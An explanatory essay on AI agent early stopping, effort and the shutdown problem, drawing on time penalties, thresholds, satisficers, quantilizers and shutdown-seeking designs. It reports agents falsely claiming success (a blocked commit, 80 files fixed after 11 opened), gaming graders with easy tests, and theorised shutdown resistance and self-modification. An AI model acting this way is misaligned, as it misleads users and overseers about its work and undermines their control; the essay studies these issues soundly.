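# Whether what makes AI agents stop is also what makes them work less hard

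## What it means for an AI agent to stop and to work less hard

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions it chooses, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. Most current agents combine a large language model, which picks the actions, with a surrounding program, called the harness, which executes them and returns the results to the model. AI safety researchers study how agents stop because people must be able to switch them off. Users worry that an agent will stop before the job is done. If whatever makes an agent ready to stop also makes it work less hard, then training it to be easy to stop would make it lazier, and training it to work harder would make it harder to stop.

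Stopping and effort can be hard to separate, as one example shows. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* reports an experiment in which a coding agent had to install an automatic error check on a Python package, fix any errors it found, and save ("commit") the result. The check found 258 errors. In one run the agent fixed none of them, tried to commit, saw the check block the attempt, and ended its work after 12 steps with a message that presented the blocked commit as a success.

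Perhaps the agent was putting in little effort and so soon ran out of things to do. Perhaps it was going to stop from the moment the error count appeared, which made starting on the repairs pointless. Or the size of the count may have caused both the low effort and the stopping. The closing message does not show which explanation is right. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that give nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and its author finds it hard to tell whether the models believe them.

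### How a run ends

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. For each situation, the policy assigns a probability to every action available to the agent. Developers shape policies partly through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Whether the trained agent pursues reward itself or something that correlated with reward during training is a separate question.

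A run is one continuous stretch of an agent's activity, from its first action to its last. Technical papers also call it an episode, a trajectory, a rollout or a history. The model still exists after a run ends, and it may be carrying out thousands of other runs at the same time. Theorists of shutdown mostly ignore this because they tend to imagine one agent with one long run.

An external stop occurs when someone other than the agent ends the run, whether by typing a command or by writing a limit into the harness. A self-stop occurs when the agent chooses to end the run, by declaring the task done or by giving up. The coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) could end a run by declaring completion or by passing the problem to a human. The harness also cut off any run that reached 80 steps, or in which the agent replied three times in a row with text and no action. That last rule is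 a borderline case because the agent's own passivity triggers it, but it counts as an external stop because the agent has not chosen to end the run. Such cut-offs are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and in one part of the collection the harness had ended nearly half of the runs.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *SWE-smith* (2025), "early termination" means that a step or cost limit cut the agent off. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), it means that the agent declared the task finished within 100 turns, which is a rough measure because a quick success would also count. By that measure, GPT-5 ended early in 13.4% of tasks, but it never declared an end in 84.5%, so an agent that rarely stops early may still be bad at finishing. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "termination miss" for when an agent carries on after giving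 its final answer, and "premature termination" for when it stops before meeting the required end conditions. The usual name for premature termination is early stopping.

Some self-stops are hard to interpret even with the full record. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that wrote down a hypothesis, then said it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction. It had used four turns and run no experiments. The paper classifies this as giving up, but judging by its wording, the agent may instead have mistaken the first stage for the whole assignment.

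An agent can also have a wish for the run to end, meaning that, other things being equal, it reliably picks the option that ends the run sooner. This definition implies nothing about feelings. An agent can lack the wish and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates this with his dog, which would rather eat the thing it has picked up on a walk but drops it on request. The dog's preference when nobody has spoken is different from its preference once asked. Some designers propose to build the wish in. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a design in which shutdown is the system's main goal, and the system does useful work as a fallback while it is too weak to reach that goal.

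Whether an external stop works on a capable agent also depends on the agent's own choices. *Human Control* (2023) models the process as a sequence in which the AI makes an early decision, the human makes a request, the AI decides whether to obey, and the AI then shuts down or doesn't. The model treats obeying and shutting down as separate steps because the AI may already have created other programs that keep running after it agrees to stop.

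### Effort and ability

Total effort is how much work the agent does over the whole run. Researchers can count it in steps, in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or in parts of the task attempted. Intensity is how hard the agent works in each step, for instance how much it reasons before acting and how carefully it checks the result. If a run has T steps and the agent spends e₁ tokens on the first, e₂ on the next and so on, then

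total effort = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = T × (average tokens per step).

A shorter run at the same intensity takes less total effort, by simple arithmetic. The open question is whether what makes an agent stop also affects how intensely it works and how much of the task it completes.

Token count is a poor measure of both when an agent stops and how hard it works. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, who says that the people who grade model answers tended to favour long ones, and that models learned to keep going because length looked like quality. Counting the parts of a task that an agent completes can give a different result. Nolan also repeats a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code agent 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had finished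 all 80, but it had opened only 11. Its total effort was low relative to the request, but Nolan doesn't report how hard it worked on those 11.

More steps may also fail to improve the result. *Termination Lag* (2026) identifies the point in a coding run when the fix is already correct, and reports that agents reach it early but keep working. Later edits can even break a correct fix, according to work by Kim and colleagues cited in the paper. Agents can also leave out work without misjudging when to finish. *Agent-Diff* (2026) labels these errors separately: one label is for planning subtasks but never attempting some of them, and the other is for concluding that the task is complete while work remains.

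Ability is what the agent could achieve if it worked as hard as it can. A bad result may reflect low ability, low effort or both. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models long chains of programming requests, with two to four hours for each request. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. Some of them may have wrongly believed they were done, and judging whether a task is finished is also an ability. To separate effort from ability, an experimenter can keep the model and the task fixed and change something that adds no skill, such as what the instructions say about grading. If the agent does more after the change, it was able to do more before it.

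### Why the shutdown problem includes competence

Research on switching agents off runs into effort by another route. The shutdown problem, in the formulation by Elliott Thornley (2024) that Thorstad takes as his starting point, is the problem of designing agents that

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

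Without the competence requirement, the problem is trivial, because a program that does nothing meets all the other requirements. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives a less trivial example, taken from Martin and colleagues. Their agent receives negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. If the agent loses one point per step, a run of T steps scores −T, so the best possible score is zero, which the agent gets by shutting down immediately. The paper describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe and not very useful.

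The agent that shuts down immediately also breaks the ban on causing a button press if the button is the only way to shut down. Thorstad removes the ban from his version because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He also replaces the button with a general request and lets the right behaviour vary with circumstances. Under his version, the agent that shuts down immediately fails only on competence.

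*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the competence requirement: the agent should continue to pursue its objectives, and do so effectively, when nobody is shutting it down. An agent that quits halfway fails to continue, and one that works to the end but skimps on every step fails to be effective. Both failures are separate from resisting shutdown.

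If a method that makes agents accept external stops also lowers their effort, the loss counts as lower competence. Researchers call performance lost to a safety measure a safety tax. Thorstad argues that the tax is high for one proposal, which trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Whether such a tax can be avoided depends on how stopping and effort are connected.

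### Four possible relations and a test

Stopping and working less hard would be most closely connected if a single mechanism controlled both. For example, a training objective could penalize the agent for every token it uses. Shorter runs and briefer steps would both reduce the penalty, and the developer would have only one number to adjust for both, the size of the penalty per token.

Stopping and working less hard could instead be separate tendencies with a common cause. Fu proposes such a cause in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on experience training these agents. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a few easy tests, and stopped as soon as those passed. Fu attributes both the early stopping and the poor work to the agents' guess that the grader checks very little. This explanation is plausible, but it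 rests largely on one practitioner's observations, and Fu concedes that the reason for the behaviour is still unclear.

Low effort might also cause an agent to stop, or the decision to stop might lower its effort. An agent that checks its work carelessly can miss faults and stop because it sees no reason to continue. An agent that is about to end its run has no reason to start a long repair. But low effort can also make a run longer, because careless steps can create mistakes that take more steps to undo. The two might also be independent, in which case a developer could change either without affecting the other.

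Researchers can tell stopping apart from working less hard by changing one, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the other changes, then doing the reverse. Effort has to mean intensity or the share of the task done, because the number of steps changes with the length of the run by definition.

| Relation | Change when the agent stops | Change how hard it works |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Effort moves | Stopping moves |
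| Common cause | Effort stays | Stopping stays |
| Effort causes stopping | Effort stays | Stopping moves |
| Stopping causes effort | Effort moves | Stopping stays |
| Independence | Effort stays | Stopping stays |

The same pattern appears whether stopping and reduced effort share a cause or are independent. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to change the suspected cause, for example by convincing the agent that its grader is strict, and see whether stopping and effort change together.

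Changes that affect only stopping or only effort are hard to find. A crude loop that forces the agent to keep going comes close to changing stopping alone, and Fu reports that it helps a lot but gives no figures. In the 258-error experiment, 41 in 100 runs began real repairs when a notice promised credit for partial repairs, compared with 1 in 100 under an all-or-nothing notice. The agent was evidently able to begin, but the notice changed the apparent value of both working and quitting, so the result is consistent with either one mechanism or a common cause. An accidental test also changed more than one thing at once. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chip maker AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy and was cutting its reasoning short. According to Nolan, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including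 an attempt to make the model more concise. That attempt was aimed at length but seems to have reduced thoroughness, though nobody can say how much of the reduction it explains and how much came from the other faults.

### What counts as a mechanism

"Mechanism" can mean a term in the objective, the formula that the agent or its training algorithm maximises, such as the charge per token. It can also mean a pressure in training that may not be written down as a formula. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems using little computing power, for economic reasons, and that this implicit goal can conflict with what users ask for. Or it can mean a signal inside the network, a pattern of activity that the model computes as it works and that affects whether it continues.

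The answer can differ between the three. An objective with a single penalty per token might produce a network with two unrelated habits, finishing at the first passing test and reasoning briefly, and a developer could later train away either habit and keep the other. Conversely, separate rewards for finishing on time and for thorough work might produce a network that relies on one internal estimate of whether further work will be worthwhile, and changing that estimate would shift both behaviours.

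Training does not determine which of these a developer gets. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which many reward functions fit an agent's training equally well and differ only in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar treat all of these functions as equally likely. Thorstad rejects that assumption because networks carry over what they learned from similar situations, though he grants that they do so imperfectly. A proof that an objective links stopping to effort therefore has to be checked on networks trained on that objective, and an experiment that separates the two in one network may fail on the next model.

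## How costs on time and good-enough thresholds decide when an agent stops

The simplest way to make an agent stop on its own is to reduce its reward the longer it works. Similarly, an oil prospector who pays for each day of drilling carries on as long as the next day is expected to bring in more than it costs. To work out how the time penalty affects an AI agent, we can assume that the agent maximises its expected reward (the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), though trained networks do this only approximately.

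### The stopping rule

Let P(n) be the probability that the agent has succeeded after n steps, R the reward for success and c the cost of each step. An agent that works for n steps and then stops can expect

value of n steps = R × P(n) − c × n.

One more step raises the first term by R × [P(n + 1) − P(n)] and costs c. The agent should therefore continue while

R × [P(n + 1) − P(n)] > c

and stop when the next step no longer pays for itself.

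Suppose an agent is trying to fix a bug. Each step has a one-in-five chance of fixing it if the earlier steps have failed, and the agent can't tell whether the bug is gone. All n steps fail with probability 0.8ⁿ, so the probability that the bug is fixed within n steps is P(n) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ. If success is worth 10, the first step adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the expected reward, and each later step adds 80% as much as the one before.

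| Step | Expected gain from this step | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 49% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 74% |
| 7 | 0.52 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 83% |

At a cost of 0.5 per step, the seventh step is worth taking and the eighth isn't, so the agent stops after 7 steps with a 79% chance of success. At a cost of 1, it stops after 4 steps with a 59% chance. Doubling the cost per step makes the agent stop sooner, do less in total and fail about twice as often. Intensity stays the same only because every step in the example is alike.

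The charge also determines how much the agent would lose from an external stop. Suppose an operator ends the run after three steps and the agent keeps whatever it has achieved. At a charge of 0.5 per step, the agent had planned four more steps, with a combined expected gain of 3.02 and a total charge of 2, so it loses 1.02. At a charge of 1, it had planned one more step, with an expected net gain of 0.02, so it loses only 0.02. The higher charge almost removes the agent's reason to resist by leaving it with almost nothing more that it wants to do. But if the agent could block the operator's order at no charge, it would still do so to gain 0.02.

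This link between stopping and effort depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose instead that a reliable test shows the agent after each step whether the bug is gone. As long as the bug remains, the next step is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, however many steps have already failed. The agent therefore works until it succeeds if the charge per step is below 2, and never starts if the charge is above 2. Raising the charge from 0.5 to 1 would have no effect on its effort.

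Many real tasks fall between these cases, because the agent sees that its attempts have failed but doesn't know whether the task is possible. Say it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bug can be fixed. After n failures, that probability has fallen to 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1), and the next step is worth twice that. After five failures, the probability is just under 25% and the next step is worth 0.49, so an agent charged 0.5 per step gives up. An agent charged 0.8 gives up after two. The charge can therefore cause both kinds of self-stop, declaring a task done without being certain and giving up on it.

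Looking only one step ahead works in these examples because the gains shrink with each step. It fails when the gains come late. If a job takes five steps at a cost of 1 each, and is worth 10 only once all five are complete, the first step gains nothing. An agent that looked one step ahead would quit immediately and miss a net gain of 5. A better planner compares the total gain from any number of further steps with their total cost. Partial credit brings some of the gain forward, which might help explain why promising it led to more real repairs in the 258-error experiment. The result would also fit an agent that plans well but doubts it could ever fix all 258 errors.

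Some developers train reasoning models with a length penalty, which deducts reward for each extra token.

### When finishing is the only way out

A charge for time can also make an agent work harder. Suppose the agent can't end its run until it succeeds, and that it learns of success immediately. Each step costs c for time and e for effort, and succeeds with probability p. On average the agent needs 1/p steps, so

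expected cost = (c + e) / p.

The agent can now choose how hard to work. In a slow mode, each step has a 0.2 chance of success and an effort cost of 0.1. In a fast mode, each step has a 0.4 chance and an effort cost of 0.5.

| Time cost per step | Expected cost, slow mode | Expected cost, fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 1.0 | (0.1 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 3.0 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 2.5 |

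The fast mode halves the expected number of steps, which halves the total time penalty. It is the better choice when the penalty is above 0.3 per step, while the slow mode is better below that. The two modes are equally good at 0.3.

A researcher who counted only steps would wrongly conclude that the switch from the slow mode to the fast mode made the agent lazier. On average, the agent takes 5 steps in the slow mode, with a total effort cost of 0.5, and 2.5 steps in the fast mode, with a total effort cost of 1.25. If the effort cost is proportional to the tokens used, the higher time cost makes the agent use five times as many tokens per step and two and a half times as many over the whole run.

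The result changes again if the agent can quit. If it receives a reward of 3 for success and nothing for quitting, it works only when its expected cost is below 3.

| Time cost per step | Best choice | Expected steps | Expected spending on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Slow mode | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Fast mode | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | Quit immediately | 0 | 0 |

The agent works slowly when the time penalty is below 0.3 per step, works fast between 0.3 and 0.7, and quits above 0.7. Effort therefore rises with the penalty at first, then drops to zero. A developer who tested only penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 would conclude that time pressure makes agents work harder, but would conclude the opposite after testing only 0.5 and 0.8.

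For a time cost to make an agent work harder, the developer has to block every lower-cost way to end the run, which is hard if the agent itself reports when it has finished. If the harness ends the run whenever the agent claims success, a false claim costs one message, while real success costs at least 2.5 on average when time costs 0.5. Unless false claims carry a large enough penalty, the time cost rewards lying about the work and doesn't make the agent work more intensely. Such a harness would have rewarded Claude Code's false report about the 80 files, whatever actually caused it. The fast mode becomes the best choice only if something other than the agent's own report determines whether the run is over.

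### Why the sign of the reward matters

A charge for time is a special case of adding the same number to the reward at every step. If a run has T steps and brings a total reward of G, then adding b to each step changes the total to

G + b × T.

Adding b to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long runs by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking of runs of different lengths may change, because a positive b favors longer runs and a negative b favors shorter ones. A penalty of 0.5 per step is b = −0.5. A fixed penalty per step therefore affects how hard an agent works only if working harder changes how long the run lasts, as it did in the choice between slow and fast modes. If the harness always ended the run after exactly ten steps, the penalty would have no effect on effort.

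*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes two standard test problems for reinforcement learning, one that penalizes each time step and one that rewards it. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line and scores −1 for each step, so it does best by finishing quickly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot scores 1 for each step plus the distance it moves, so it does best by staying upright and keeping the run going.

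Carey also trained an agent on a version of Mountain Car that rewarded the car at each step for being further to the right. The agent drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there until the run ended, without going on to the finish line. This is probably because crossing the line would have stopped the rewards, whereas under the original scoring it stops the penalties that build up at each step.

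The most general treatment of reward sign concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's model of the world assigns a probability to each possible percept, and for technical reasons these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

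chance of death at this step = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all percepts).

For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.9, there is a 10% chance that no percept arrives. This interpretation makes sense because AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it has no such history to use and never acts again.

Martin and colleagues then prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, missing probability is equivalent to a state that the agent can never leave and in which its reward is always zero. They are equivalent because a future in which no percept arrives adds nothing to the expected reward, just like a future in which every reward is zero. Death therefore has a value of zero, even though nobody programmed that value into the agent.

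Since death stays fixed at zero, it is the worst possible outcome when the other rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. For example, if staying alive would bring an agent 0.6 per step for ten steps, the total is 6, and death is worse. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes this to −0.4 per step, a total of −4, and death is better. Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards can't be negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, so long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

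This is surprising because shifting all rewards by the same amount normally makes no difference in this kind of theory. Every future normally lasts equally long, so the shift adds the same total to each. Death makes some futures shorter, so the added totals differ. A designer can make them equal again by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

Discounting is another way to give an agent a reason to hurry. It makes later rewards count for less, for example by multiplying a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. If no reward is negative, discounting cannot make the total negative, so the agent has no reason to quit with nothing. A developer who wants agents to work promptly, without making it attractive to abandon hard tasks, therefore has some reason to prefer discounting to a penalty for each step.

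An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a further difficulty because it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI starts out considering two worlds equally likely: one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and an otherwise identical one in which it can't die. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the safe world. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows falls towards zero in the long run, whatever the true danger. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

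By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted its run to end would become less confident in a method each time the method failed. Training agents on many short runs largely avoids this bias, because the training algorithm processes the runs that ended as well as those that continued.

Martin and colleagues connect their results to the shutdown problem by tentatively proposing negative rewards as a tripwire. These rewards would give an agent an incentive to die, so it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until nobody could control it. They also warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. Designs that make shutdown the agent's main goal face similar difficulties.

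If only some of the rewards are negative, however, greater competence can have the opposite effect. Suppose rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5, and an agent can end its run at any time for zero. An agent skilled enough to earn 0.2 per step continues, while a weaker one that would earn −0.2 per step quits. The tripwire works only if even the most capable agent expects negative rewards from continuing, so the designer has to set the whole range below zero. An agent that can easily end its run would then do so before doing any useful work.

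### An agent with no cost and no threshold

With no penalty for taking more time, the agent in the bug-fixing example would never stop, because even after 50 steps the next step is still worth about 0.00003. Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this point with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In MIRI's transcript of his talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), he treats the broom as an AI system whose utility, the number it tries to maximize, is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

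Even with its reward limited to 1, the broom has a reason to keep working, because it is never certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9%, its expected utility is 0.999, and it can raise that number by adding water in case there is a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

Even a small penalty for each bucket would stop the broom. At 99.9%, further work can add at most 0.001 in total, so a broom penalised 0.001 per bucket would have no reason to fetch another. But the penalty would limit only the number of buckets, so the broom could still divert a river into the workshop if that counted as a single step. Soares lists other things Mickey cares about that the objective leaves out, and assigns −10 to a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 to somebody's death. A time penalty covers neither, and it could even favour the river because it rewards speed.

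The objective that keeps the broom working also gives it a reason to resist an external stop. Soares argues that a system that can recognise that shutdown would lower its expected score has an incentive to prevent it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. At 99.9%, shutdown would lower the broom's expected score by at most 0.001, but nothing in its objective penalises resistance.

In Soares's account, people want the broom to fill the cauldron without, in some intuitive sense, trying too hard, even when it has resources to spare. Researchers at MIRI call the problem of making this idea precise "mild optimisation". They treat it separately from the related problems of keeping an agent away from bizarre plans and keeping it from causing large side effects. The separation matters because an agent could stop promptly after using a bizarre plan, or could follow an ordinary plan for far too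 long.

### Stopping when the result is good enough

A threshold is the most direct way to tell an agent when to stop. The agent works until its estimated chance of success reaches a set level, then stops. In the bug-fixing example, an agent with a 95% threshold takes 14 steps, because the chance of success after 13 is only 94.5%. With a 75% threshold it takes 7 steps, the same number as with a cost of 0.5 per step.

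An observer who saw only that run couldn't tell whether the agent stopped because of a good-enough threshold or a cost on time. The two lead the agent to stop at different points when the task changes.

| Task | Agent that pays 0.5 per step | Agent with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-five chance per step, reward 10 | 7 steps, 79% success | 7 steps, 79% success |
| The same chance, reward 20 | 10 steps, 89% success | 7 steps, 79% success |
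| One-in-ten chance per step, reward 10 | 7 steps, 52% success | 14 steps, 77% success |
| One-in-25 chance per step, reward 10 | No steps | 34 steps, 75% success |

The agent that is penalized for taking time works longer when success is worth more, and doesn't start a task that is too hard to justify the time. The agent with a threshold works longer on harder tasks, regardless of how much success is worth. If it can never reach 75%, perhaps because it lacks a necessary tool, it never stops. A developer who wants an agent to persist with hard problems might prefer the threshold, but would also need to limit the number of steps so that the agent stops on impossible ones.

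Unlike a penalty on time, a threshold alone doesn't determine how hard an agent works before it stops. If neither time nor effort is penalized, the agent has no reason to prefer a fast mode to a slow one, since either reaches the threshold. A developer could therefore use a threshold to set when the agent stops and a separate penalty on effort to set how hard it works. The two aren't fully separate, because a higher threshold requires more total work unless each step becomes more effective.

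All this assumes that the agent estimates its chance of success honestly and accurately. An agent that overrates its work reaches 75% by its own estimate long before its actual chance is that high, so it stops early and looks lazy. Raising the threshold would help only if further checking changed the estimate.

### Why a satisficer might not stop

Researchers call an agent a satisficer if it accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. A maximiser, by contrast, always picks the option with the highest expected utility. For example, a satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9 can accept being 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips.

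This sounds like an agent that stops, but its rule governs which plans are acceptable, and an acceptable plan may involve endless work. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives an argument for agents that can rewrite themselves:

1. A maximiser never does worse, in expected utility, than an otherwise identical agent that sometimes settles for less.
2. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it would also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser take over.
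3. If rewriting itself is easier than carrying out the plan, then becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target.

A satisficer could also leave its own code unchanged and build a separate maximiser, which would keep working after the satisficer had stopped.

A satisficer whose present plan already reaches the target has no reason to become a maximiser, which weakens the conclusion that satisficers *want* to do so. But it also has no reason to avoid the change, because both options meet the target and the rule gives no way to choose between them. The outcome may depend on which option the agent considers first. A small penalty on effort would break the tie in favour of whichever option required less work, though becoming a maximiser might well be the easier of the two.

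In some situations a satisficer has to change itself to reach its target. Armstrong credits a reader with an example in which an agent with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether it receives 8 paperclips or moves on to a second round, where the host offers 9 and then, if the agent declines, 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10, so it expects an average of 9. The agent can therefore meet its target only by making sure before the toss that it won't accept 9. An agent that chose a complete strategy at the start, instead of judging each offer separately, would reach the same result without changing itself.

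Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Once the agent reaches the threshold, new information could lower its estimate, so the agent could protect the estimate by disconnecting its sensors or switching itself off. A broom that did this would stop fetching water, as its designer wanted, but it wouldn't notice a leak.

### Quantilizers limit the choice of plan

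A quantilizer is an attempt to make mild optimisation precise. Jessica Taylor developed the proposal as a research fellow at MIRI for a paper presented in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each available action, based for example on how likely a person would be to take it. A quantilizer with a setting of q ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution (the top tenth if q = 0.1) and picks at random from that part, in proportion to the base probabilities.

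At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it moves toward picking the best action in that distribution. Values in between let a designer choose how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour in pursuit of a high score.

The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, it can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as before:

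probability under the quantilizer ≤ (base probability) / q.

Suppose each action carries some hidden cost that the utility leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q.

So a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If people would choose to flood the workshop once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would flood it at most once in 1,000. A maximiser would flood it every time if flooding had the highest expected utility.

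The bound also helps answer Armstrong's argument about satisficers. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never hand a task to a maximiser, that action has a very low probability in the base distribution, and the quantilizer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

None of this determines when the agent stops. Suppose the agent chooses one step at a time, and people doing the same task stop at a certain point 2% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would stop there at most 20% of the time, and never if stopping ranked below the top tenth of actions. The bound prevents the agent from stopping more than ten times as often as people do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent ever stops.

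If the agent chooses among complete plans, each plan includes when to stop, so the quantilizer's stopping behaviour comes from the people who supplied the plans. The top tenth of plans may consist mostly of the longest and most careful ones if the utility counts only success, but of short ones if it also penalizes time. In either case, q doesn't measure effort. A quantilizer with q = 1 that imitated very hard-working people would work very hard, and ranking thousands of plans to pick from the top tenth might take a lot of computation.

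Carey tested quantilizers on Hopper, Mountain Car and a pinball video game, each with a reward that differed from what the designer really wanted. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing (901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for pinball). In all three tasks, they did better by the designer's standard than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory had predicted the best results in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. These small experiments with approximate quantilizers show that limiting optimisation can prevent some damage from a faulty reward, but not that it reliably improves on copying people.

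Long runs also weaken the guarantee for an agent that quantilizes each step separately. Each choice can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply over a run. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the single-step limit of 10 for a whole ten-step run, a developer would have to quantilize over complete runs. If the agent chooses step by step, the developer needs a separate rule that ends the run while the combined factor is still small.

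## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

An agent that pays for each step stops when more work would cost it more than it gains, but it has no interest in stopping as such. Some researchers propose to give it one. The most detailed case comes from two philosophers, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Their proposal has three steps:

1. The developer gives the AI a single final goal, which is to be shut down. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
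2. The developer puts barriers between the AI and shutdown, for instance by locking the shutdown button in a safe.
3. People offer to remove the barriers once the AI has completed tasks for them.

An AI whose goal is to be shut down works only because work leads to shutdown, much as someone might do a dull job only for the pay. The goal doesn't depend on the job, so the same design could be used for an AI that writes code and one that manages a business.

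The proposal depends on strong barriers to shutdown, because an AI that can get past them will shut down before it has done anything useful. Goldstein and Robinson want the task to be the easiest path to shutdown, and any other path to require much greater ability. *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a half-joking essay by Slime Mold Time Mold, adds that the AI should find it easier to do the task than to end itself in some other way, and easier to end itself than to kill the operator. The essay borrows from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which creatures called Meeseeks find existence painful and vanish once they have done the job they were created for. If the job is too hard, they may decide to kill the person who set it. Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) used the same creatures to present a similar proposal on the forum LessWrong, twelve days before a draft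 by Goldstein and Robinson appeared there.

### Three claimed benefits

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is an unusually easy goal to define. Nobody knows how to express human flourishing as a reward function, but a trainer could reward the AI each time it presses a shutdown button. They concede that the AI might come to care about the button itself, and then disable the button so that pressing it no longer caused a shutdown. One remedy they mention is negative rewards, which make death attractive to AIXI.

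Training could also go wrong if it rewarded progress towards shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that can reach a valuable state only by passing through an intermediate one. If the reward function gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent may do best by staying there, because it can collect the small reward at every step and the large one only rarely. Shutdown looks like an extreme case, since the agent can collect that reward only once. If shutdown brought 20 points and each step spent beside the button brought 1, an agent that maximised its total would put off pressing the button for as long as it could.

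Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by computing power, so that the AI reaches its goal when it uses less than a threshold amount. Under this definition, working less hard could count as stopping. If the threshold were a tenth of normal use, an AI that cut its reasoning to a twentieth of normal would count as shut down while it was still sending answers. A threshold close to zero would avoid this.

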